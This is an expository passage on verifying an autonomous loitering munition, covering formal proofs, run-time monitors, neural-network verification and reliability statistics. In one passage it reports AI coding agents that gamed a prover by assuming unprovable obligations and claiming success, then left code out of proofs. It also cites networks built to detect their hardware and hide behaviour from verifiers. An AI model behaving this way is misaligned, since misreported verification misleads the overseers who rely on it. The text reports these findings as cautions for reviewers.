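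The HACMS result applies only partly to the munition. On the helicopter, hijacked camera software could at worst send incorrect data to the mission management program, which checked the data. The aircraft could fly safely without the camera. The munition's recogniser is also camera software, but its output helps decide whether to attack. A verified kernel could stop a faulty or hijacked recogniser from changing the position or cancelling an abort, but not from labelling a crane lorry as a gun.

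### Verifying decisions apart from perception

Other researchers have applied model checking to the choices an autonomous system makes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes Ethan, a software agent that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and was tested in scenarios with unmanned aircraft. (This is Michael Fisher, not the Kathleen Fisher who helped manage HACMS.) In an exceptional situation, a separate planner proposes several courses of action and labels each with any principles it would violate, such as the rule against colliding with people or one of the Rules of the Air. Ethan then ranks the plans by a fixed ethical policy. The researchers used a model checker to verify that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

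The result holds however good or bad the planner is, so it gives no assurance that the planner's labels are correct. If the planner marks a field full of walkers as empty, Ethan can choose to crash there while following its policy exactly. Dennis and Fisher observe that case studies of such systems either gathered facts by very simple means or used an oracle to supply them.

The munition's fourth requirement, R4, shows the gap in symbols. Let B(lawful) mean that the software believes the target to be lawful. A model checker can prove

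G (release → B(lawful)),

but R4 requires

G (release → lawful).

The second formula follows from the first only if the software never wrongly believes that a target is lawful, written G (B(lawful) → lawful). Whether this holds depends on the sensors, the recognisers and the battlefield, so no analysis of the decision software can establish it. Separating the two formulas is still useful because, if the first holds, an unlawful attack must start with a false belief, and testers know to concentrate on perception.

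Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" has the same division. Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed it to sit between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It converts sensor readings and map data into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark." It then checks the attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the mission's orders. The governor blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation calls for it. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It still blocks the attack if that harm would be too great for the target's military importance.

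In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor suppressed the attack because one of its rules protected cultural property, which included the cemetery.

Engineers can check these rules thoroughly. A computer could quickly test all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 logical statements and confirm that none with a nearby landmark leads to an attack. But if the map omits the cemetery, the software never receives the statement that a landmark is nearby, so the prohibition never applies. Designers could instead require a positive statement that no protected site is nearby. Gaps in the map would then block attacks, although a false statement would still allow one. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's team assumed targets could be identified accurately and gave the software the relevant facts in the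 test scenarios. The simulation therefore shows that the governor applies its rules when given correct facts, but not how often a real aircraft would have those facts.

### Monitors with a safe fallback

A run-time monitor intervenes when a complex component is about to break a limit. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a much simpler, verified controller takes over if the system approaches a dangerous state. The standard practice ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement for aircraft whose functions are too complex to verify fully. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the fallback.

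Suppose the crew want a monitor that keeps the munition itself inside its area, and the fallback is a hard turn away from the boundary. At 50 metres a second, with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the turn has a radius of 50²/10 = 250 metres. This is the distance the munition needs to turn away if it heads directly at a straight boundary in still air. If the monitor runs every tenth of a second, the munition can cover another 5 metres before the next check, and navigation error can add 10 metres. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback when the estimated distance to the boundary is 265 metres or less.

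The monitor has to switch to the fallback, a turn away from the boundary, before the munition reaches the boundary, so the proof has to cover the turn as well as the limit. Let K be the set of positions, speeds and headings from which the turn keeps the munition inside the area. Engineers have to prove that a turn begun in K never crosses the boundary. They also have to prove that, if the monitor doesn't switch, the munition will still be in K at the next check, whatever the complex software commands in between. A corner of the area needs more room, because a turn away from one side may lead across the other. Wind also adds to the distance needed. The monitor has to run on time, and the complex software must have no way to block it.

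In the last phase of HACMS, engineers gave both aircraft such a monitor, a geofence that overrode any behaviour that would take them out of a defined area. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter's version was proved functionally correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering. Some designs physically separate the monitor from the system it checks. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection robot for nuclear plants whose proposed safety system runs in parallel with its control system and independently of it.

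The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a monitor with a long service record. It repeatedly calculates the recovery path it would fly and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the pilot has almost no room left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. In 2016 it recovered an aircraft over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

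Those rescues are good evidence that the principle works outside a laboratory. They don't give a failure rate, because the count omits any cases in which the system should have acted and did not. Although the system guards against a human pilot's errors, it makes little difference whether a dangerous command comes from a person or a neural network, because this kind of monitor checks only where the aircraft is going.

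### Why R4 has no comparable monitor

Altitude and boundary monitors work because a simple, well-understood sensor can measure how close the danger is, and because the fallback is nearly always acceptable. A radar altimeter measures height without interpreting the scene, and an unnecessary pull-up delays the pilot by a few seconds. Even so, the developers of the F-16's system ranked interference with the pilot as a more serious concern than a missed rescue, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

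No instrument measures whether a target is lawful. A monitor that had to recognise a surrender, for example, would probably need a learned component. It would then be about as complex as the software it monitored, and just as hard to verify. Such a monitor might still catch some errors, but nobody could prove that it catches them all.

The fallback is also less satisfactory. Holding fire can never breach R4, which only restricts attacks, but a gun left unattacked may go on shelling a town or the soldiers who launched the munition. A monitor that blocks every attack satisfies R4 but makes the weapon useless. Commanders therefore have to decide how many missed targets they will accept to prevent one unlawful attack, and a proof can't settle that. If the munition refers doubtful cases to an operator instead, it depends on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

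Monitors can still enforce the parts of R4 that engineers can state exactly, such as a minimum distance from listed hospitals or a limit on how many munitions attack in the same area. These limits use positions and counts, so the proofs would resemble those for R1.

### Proofs written by AI

Proving software correct has long taken too much work for most projects. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. According to Donaldson, one later addition to the kernel required about a person-year of new verification.

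AI has sharply reduced the effort of writing formal proofs. Donaldson, who spent years trying to make formal methods work on large programs, considers the leading models of late 2025 a step change. Nobody has to trust the model, because a proof assistant rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs in which many tasks share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 theorems in its core and gave the statements to Claude Opus 4.7. The model proved them all without expert help in about 380 hours of running time, 79% of them at the first attempt. It also proved 72 theorems in an unfinished translation of Iris. No proofs of these theorems existed yet, so it could not have memorised them. In both cases, people had already written the theorem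 statements.

AI agents can write the program too. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that agents produced most of about 78,000 lines of security software, for which an automatic prover settled 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand, based on a single comparison of about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer. For most of the modules, the proofs established only that the code would not crash or misuse memory, not that it would do the right thing.

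*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts the cost of using AI to prove the 70,000 to 140,000 goals recorded for seL4, an operating-system kernel, at roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The munition's decision rules would be far smaller than that kernel, so a buyer could reasonably require the supplier to prove R1, R2 and the exact comparisons in R3, and to repeat the proofs after every software update.

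Making proofs easier to produce does not correct errors in the specification. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the software exchanged messages with an independent program. On another task, an agent instructed the prover to assume the obligations it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents left pieces of code out of the proof instead. Reviewers of an AI-written proof therefore need a list of everything that it assumes or leaves out.

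A specification can also be too permissive. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that a specification may be good enough to verify one program and still allow incorrect ones, and that even experts overlook subtle errors. Suppose an agent writes R2 so that "abort" becomes true when the decision rules read the message, rather than when it reaches the radio. Software that reads its messages once a minute would then satisfy R2, even though the munition could attack 59 seconds after the abort command arrived.

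*Specula* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes formal specifications of existing software and model-checks them without human help. Such a system could reveal many faults in the munition's code. But if the agents infer the intended behaviour from the code, they may treat a mistake as intended. The people who will answer for the weapon should therefore decide whether an abort counts from its arrival at the radio and how long a delay is acceptable.

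Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't make the model of the world more accurate. An AI agent can show in minutes that an 11-metre margin is enough for a navigation error of 10 metres. But to learn whether the error stays below 10 metres when an enemy is sending false satellite signals, engineers have to fly the receiver through such signals and measure the error.

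## Proving properties of learned components

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove properties of it too. The recogniser takes a picture as a long list of numbers and computes a score for each label using a fixed series of sums and simple operations. A proof about such a function f shows that for every input x in a defined set X, the output f(x) lies in a defined set Y.

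Let x₀ be a test picture of a crane lorry, and let X be all the pictures in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). Let Y be all the outputs in which "lorry" scores higher than "gun". If the recogniser's output f(x) is in Y for every x in X, changing each pixel value by up to ε cannot make the recogniser label this lorry as a gun. Researchers call this property local robustness. X is too large to test every picture in it. If ε is one brightness level out of 255 and the picture has 150,528 pixel values, each value can rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, so X contains up to 3 to the power of 150,528 pictures.

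### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0, so that ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Suppose a tiny network has one input x, the brightness of the scene on a scale from −1 to 1, and one output z, the score for "gun". It has four ReLUs in two layers:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), m = a + b

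c = ReLU(m − 0.5), d = ReLU(0.5 − m), z = c + d

Engineers want to prove that z never exceeds 0.9, the threshold in R3, at any brightness.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each quantity could have. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and m lies between 0 and 2. So c is at most 1.5, d is at most 0.5 and z is at most 2, and the proof fails because this bound on z is above 0.9.

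The network is in fact safe. The bound is loose because intervals don't track the connection between a and b. They allow both to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, so the upper bound on m is twice the true maximum of 1. The same thing happens in the second layer, where the bound on z is four times the true maximum of 0.5. In a deep network, the bounds can become too wide to prove anything useful.

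Splitting the problem into cases restores the lost precision. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. In both cases m is at most 1. Splitting each case again at m = 0.5 makes either c or d equal to 0, and the other is at most 0.5.

| | No split | Split at x = 0 | Also split at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to check | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Upper bound on m | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound on z | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

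With four cases, the engineers have proved that the score stays below 0.9. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs may need 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

A tool can postpone splitting by bounding each ReLU with a formula in x rather than a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two formulas, x cancels out and m is at most 1. The same step in the second layer gives z ≤ 0.5 without splitting. Such linear bounds are rarely enough on their own for larger networks, and the leading tools combine them with splitting.

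### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs. The five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

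In the worst case, 300 ReLUs produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex reduces this number by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a violation. It repairs the inconsistency later and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

| Property | Result | Total time |
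|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If it is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
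| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the 1 network checked | – |
| If the separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to correct it. Another property failed because the specification was wrong, even though the inputs were five physical quantities that engineers understood well. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice.

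### What the tools can settle in 2026

An annual competition gives verification tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, either proving the property or finding a counterexample within a limit of about two minutes per case. Across the 3,373 cases in the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182 and left about 6% unsettled. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

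The 6% is an average over very different problems. Nearly a third of the cases came from one set of small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled every one of those. Its results on image networks varied much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A classifier of small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
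| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 each | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Its structure, its training, the size of ε and the choice of pictures also matter. The vision transformer problems, for example, excluded the pictures that a basic method could already verify.

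The traffic-sign networks perform a task fairly similar to the recogniser's, and no tool proved any property of them. The most accurate network classifies about 96% of German signs correctly, yet the winning tool found altered pictures that changed the answer in most of the cases it tried. These counterexamples are useful because testers can judge whether each altered picture could occur in practice.

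Reviewers should treat the verdict "proved" with more caution here than in the previous section, where a proof assistant checked every step. The competition's organisers accept the verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and requiring proofs that a separate program can check is still a long-term goal. One competitor, ACT, reported proving all 200 vision-transformer cases but received penalties for ten results on other networks. A buyer could ask for the same verdict from two independently written tools, which would reduce but not remove the risk of a software error.

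### Guarantees for very large networks

Designers can make verification easier by building the guarantee into the network. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by an amount r can change the output by at most K × r. Suppose a network with K = 1 gives a positive output for "gun" and a negative one for "lorry", and outputs −0.4 for a certain picture. No change to the picture smaller than 0.4 can raise the output to zero, so the label stays "lorry". The check takes a single run of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

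The guarantee still covers only small changes. Hu and colleagues measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared differences in pixel values, and the results they highlight are for changes of up to 1. In a picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of size 1 could turn one value from black to white, or alter every value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. Snow that brightens a tenth of the picture by half the full range makes a change of size 61.

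Randomised smoothing can certify a network without analysing its structure. Testers make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each, run the network on all of them and take the most common label. If nearly every noisy copy gets the label "lorry", then a slightly different picture must also get a majority for "lorry", because its noisy copies largely overlap with those of the original. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives the size of change that cannot alter the winning label as

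r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64.

Testers cannot calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly, so they estimate them from the sample of noisy copies. The estimate can be wrong by chance, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If testers accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false. The sample also limits how much they can certify. If all 100,000 copies get the label "lorry", p₁ is about 0.99993 at that level of risk, and r is about 1.9. Even a unanimous vote therefore covers a change of little more than one brightness level in every value.

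*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands. This is a serious problem for a munition, which would have to hold a vote on every picture in flight because the guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the recogniser. At ten pictures a second and 100,000 copies of each, it would have to run the network a million times a second. Testers don't need the network's weights, however, so they could apply the method even to a sealed recogniser, provided it accepts their pictures.

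### Why "combatant" is not a set of pixels

The condition that no pixel value changes by more than ε is easy to write as |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. R4 would need other proofs, for example that the munition never attacks when a picture shows a person surrendering. X would have to be the set of all such pictures, and nobody knows how to define that set. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a white cloth or laying down their weapons, and they may do so in smoke, at dusk or half hidden by a wall.

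A program that could tell whether any given picture belonged in X would be a perfect recogniser of surrender. Engineers who had such a program would install it in the munition rather than use it to check a less accurate network. If they defined X with another trained network, the proof would show only that the two networks classify pictures the same way.

"Combatant" presents a more basic difficulty, because a picture may not show whether someone is one. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his animals, and the two pictures could be identical. What makes the man a lawful target may be his membership of an armed force or something he did an hour earlier, and neither need be visible. When the pictures are identical, no recogniser that works from the picture alone can classify both men correctly, so no proof can show that it does.

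Local robustness avoids the problem of definition by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled, but it covers only pictures almost identical to that one. The traffic-sign network that reads 96% of German signs correctly reads only about 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even when the test includes only sign types found in the German collection. Proofs about small changes to German pictures wouldn't have predicted that drop. A recogniser can also be robust when it is wrong. If it labels a crane lorry as a gun with a score of 0.97, a valid proof may show that it does the same for every slightly altered version of the picture.

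### Which obstacles better tools could remove

Scale is the obstacle that better tools are already reducing. One ACAS Xu property took Katz and colleagues 110 hours in 2017, while the best tools of 2026 settle many of the same cases in seconds. Exponential growth remains possible, so a recogniser that its designers never meant to verify may still defeat every tool. Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to cost accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several networks trained in this way on a standard set of small pictures:

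| Change per pixel value (levels out of 255) | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 8 | 57% | 35% |

A less accurate recogniser in a weapon means more mistaken attacks or missed targets, so a buyer should ask how many more ordinary errors the recogniser will make as a result before demanding robustness proofs.

A faster verifier would not supply the missing specification. Lawyers and commanders can agree on more examples of surrender, and engineers can collect pictures of them, but a larger set of examples still does not define surrender.

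Better tools could partly overcome the third obstacle, unmodelled sensors and surroundings. Engineers can add lens blur, vibration and dead pixels to X, and stronger tools let them include more such effects. As with the navigation error, though, only measurements can show whether the real camera stays within the modelled limits. Farrell and colleagues describe a project to grasp space debris whose requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation until tests on a physical rig revealed the hardware's limits. They also describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, for which engineers verified the networks that interpret sonar images but only partly knew how the vehicle would move in ocean currents.

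A proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it, because most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas real processors round them. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 when the processor works from left to right, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that detect which kind of computer they are running on and change their answers accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a recogniser that passes verification on a workstation and misbehaves on the munition's own processor. Checking the file's digital fingerprint would not help, because the file would be the same in both places. Testers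 should at least repeat their tests on the munition's processor. Szász and colleagues also suggest using fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error and could allow proofs that hold for the deployed network.

### Control networks with few inputs

Networks that steer offer the best case for proving properties of learned components, because their inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can write X in metres and degrees. ACAS Xu belongs to this group, and recent tools have gone further. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases about the stability of a controller for a simulated quadcopter, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. It also settled all 12 cases in a set of control tasks, finding half of the properties false. Those properties had to hold for every state within wide limits, rather than near a few chosen points.

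A controller's actions affect its next inputs, so engineers ideally want proofs about the whole loop over time. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved what the networks advise at a single moment and left for later whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition on such closed loops, in which four tools attempted 12 problems.

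If the munition used a neural network as its autopilot, a buyer could reasonably ask for proofs of this kind. The proofs would still depend on a model of how the munition flies. In the quadcopter problem, the flight model was itself a small neural network trained to approximate the aircraft's motion. Proofs about the autopilot also do not cover the recogniser's errors.

### Simulated scenes and internal representations

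Another way to handle the missing specification is to define X by scenes instead of pixels. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a generator, a network that draws a road picture from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that vary the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. Two tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. In a similar problem based on pictures from a taxiing aircraft, nine tools settled all 60 cases.

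This is an advance because people can interpret and discuss a statement about every distance between, say, 30 and 31 metres. But the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, which may not include a gun under netting or a lorry in snow. Engineers have to compare generated pictures with real ones to find out how much is missing.

The ranges can also be very small. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement in a room, typically limited to a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 cases. A munition flying at 50 metres a second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in 0.2 microseconds.

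Engineers can instead define X inside the network, using the intermediate numbers it computes. For the competition's text classifiers, the people who set the problem reworded a sentence many times without changing its meaning and converted each version into a point with 30 coordinates. They asked the tools to prove that every point in the smallest box containing those points gets the same label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and disproving it in the rest. Engineers could build a similar box from pictures of people surrendering. It would be a precise specification, but nobody could guarantee that a picture of the next person to surrender would fall inside it. The box might also include points that correspond to no possible picture, and a counterexample there would be a false alarm.

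A recogniser could also report concepts that people can name, such as a barrel, a turret or raised hands, and explicit rules could combine them. After an error, testers could then see which concept was wrong. The rules would be as easy to verify as the munition's other decision rules, but they would depend just as much on learned components for their inputs. "Raised hands" is easier to define than "surrendering", but neither can be defined as a set of pixels.

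### Interpretability as supporting evidence

Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal features of a network produce its answers. If they found that the recogniser identifies guns mainly by the desert behind them, reviewers would have good reason to reject it even if its test score was high.

Most such findings concern one input at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to extend them to every input in a small neighbourhood, using language models of up to 124 million parameters. The certificates rely on a safety multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 let some false certificates through. With a multiplier of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks contradicted none of the certificates in 450 checks, but raising the multiplier reduced the share of predictions that the method could certify at one neighbourhood size from 54% to 40%. The researchers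 had to find a safe multiplier by experiment, so this is good evidence but not proof, and it comes from models that process text.

Interpretability is more useful for deciding what to test. An analysis might suggest that the recogniser depends heavily on the gun's barrel. Other features could still matter in other pictures, but testers would know to try guns with hidden barrels and lorries carrying long pipes.

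## Inferring reliability from numbers of trials

Inspection, proof and interpretability can reveal faults, but none shows how often the recogniser will mislabel vehicles it has never seen. To estimate that, testers have to run trials and count the failures. They can then put a numerical limit on the failure probability, but only for missions that resemble the trials.

### What a run of clean trials supports

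Suppose the munition fails on any one flight with probability p, and the flights are independent. The chance that n flights all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so testers who see one can reject the large values. By convention, they reject every value that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

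p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit. It is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 59 clean flights, the limit is just under 5%. A limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean flights, and one below 0.01% requires about 30,000. Even 0.1% may be too high for a weapon used in large numbers, since 10,000 launches at that rate would produce about ten failures.

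The number of trials needed depends on the confidence level as well as the limit set on the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, only 693 flights without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1%, while 99% confidence would take 4,603. A supplier's quoted failure rate is therefore incomplete without a confidence level.

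The probability that the true rate is below the limit depends on both the trial results and how good the munition was likely to be before the trials, as in Bertolino and Strigini's example of the 10,000 programs. 95% confidence therefore does not mean that this probability is 95%.

### What one failure costs

If one flight fails, testers need the value of p at which the chance of no more than one failure is 5%:

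(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For a limit of 0.1%, n rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. With two failures, it rises to about 6,290.

Testers should choose the number of flights and the permitted failures in advance. Suppose they plan to accept a munition after 2,995 flights without a failure but, when one flight fails, decide to continue to 4,742 and accept it if no other flight fails. A munition that really fails on 0.1% of flights would then have a 7.6% chance of acceptance, instead of 5% under the original plan, because the extension adds a second way to pass.

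After a failure, engineers usually correct the fault and may want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the old trials, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the paper's example, the aim is a 99% probability that software will succeed on the next 46 occasions when it has to act. If the assessor initially treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, this takes 4,602 clean trials, or 9,229 trials in total if one fails and is kept in the count. Testers who restarted after a failure on trial 1,000 would stop at trial 5,602 if they saw no more failures. Under the cautious rule, a successful repair doesn't reduce the number of trials required, but the rule protects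 against a repair that misses the fault or introduces another.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight-control and similar software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

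A possible shortcut is to track how quickly the software improves as engineers remove faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Testing ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

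Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that failure-free testing alone could not demonstrate such reliability in any feasible time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

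If all failure probabilities are equally likely before testing, the probability that n clean trials will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half for large n. After 3,000 clean flights, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is therefore only about even.

An army might accept a much higher failure rate for the munition than one in a billion, perhaps one in 10,000. Testing for that rate would be very expensive but possible. About 30,000 flights without a failure could support a claim that the munition meets it, if nobody changed the software during the programme.

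Kalra and Paddock did similar calculations for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

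Crashes are much easier to measure because they are more common. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same fleet could drive the necessary 1.6 million crash-free miles in about a month. Testers of the munition can similarly count wrong labels, which are easier to observe and probably far more common than unlawful attacks, although a wrong label is only one possible cause of a breach of R4.

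Testers can also drive cars on the roads that customers will use, but they cannot test a munition in a war that has not started.

### Adding earlier evidence cautiously

If engineers have already proved the munition's decision rules correct, it seems wasteful to ignore that proof when testing them. Bayesian inference can include such evidence, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion is very sensitive to the probabilities that the assessor chose without evidence.

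Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less input from the assessor. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a particular unsafe state is below 0.001, and specifies nothing else. The method takes the least favourable result across every set of probabilities consistent with that statement.

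Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that the failure probability is at most ε. The assessor wants to show that it is below a higher limit p. If all n trials pass, the least favourable case places the whole of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the failure probability is below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000, p is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor wants to be 95% confident. The number of flights depends heavily on θ:

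| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary bound requires 2,995 flights whatever the assessor believed before testing. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found that RAND's requirement of 275 million test miles fell to 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. It rose to 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident.

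A single failure can eliminate the saving from prior confidence. If the assessor has 90% prior confidence and also accepts that no such munition can fail less often than once in a million flights, one failure raises the requirement from 830 flights to about 7,660, well above the 4,740 for the ordinary bound. A munition with a one-in-a-million failure rate would almost never fail in a few thousand flights, so a cautious assessor has to treat the failure as strong evidence that the munition misses the reliability target.

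The prior confidence therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. They also see a strong basis for confidence in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The munition's boundary monitor and abort logic fit this description, so the method could greatly reduce the number of flights needed for R1 and R2. It helps much less with R4, because there is no comparable history of recognisers that performed as expected in a new war.

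Suppliers also have an interest in a high θ, so assessors independent of the supplier should set it before the first flight. Even then, the method cannot support a better claim than the one the assessor started with. If the prior evidence concerns only a rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of flights without a failure will support a rate of 1 in 20,000.

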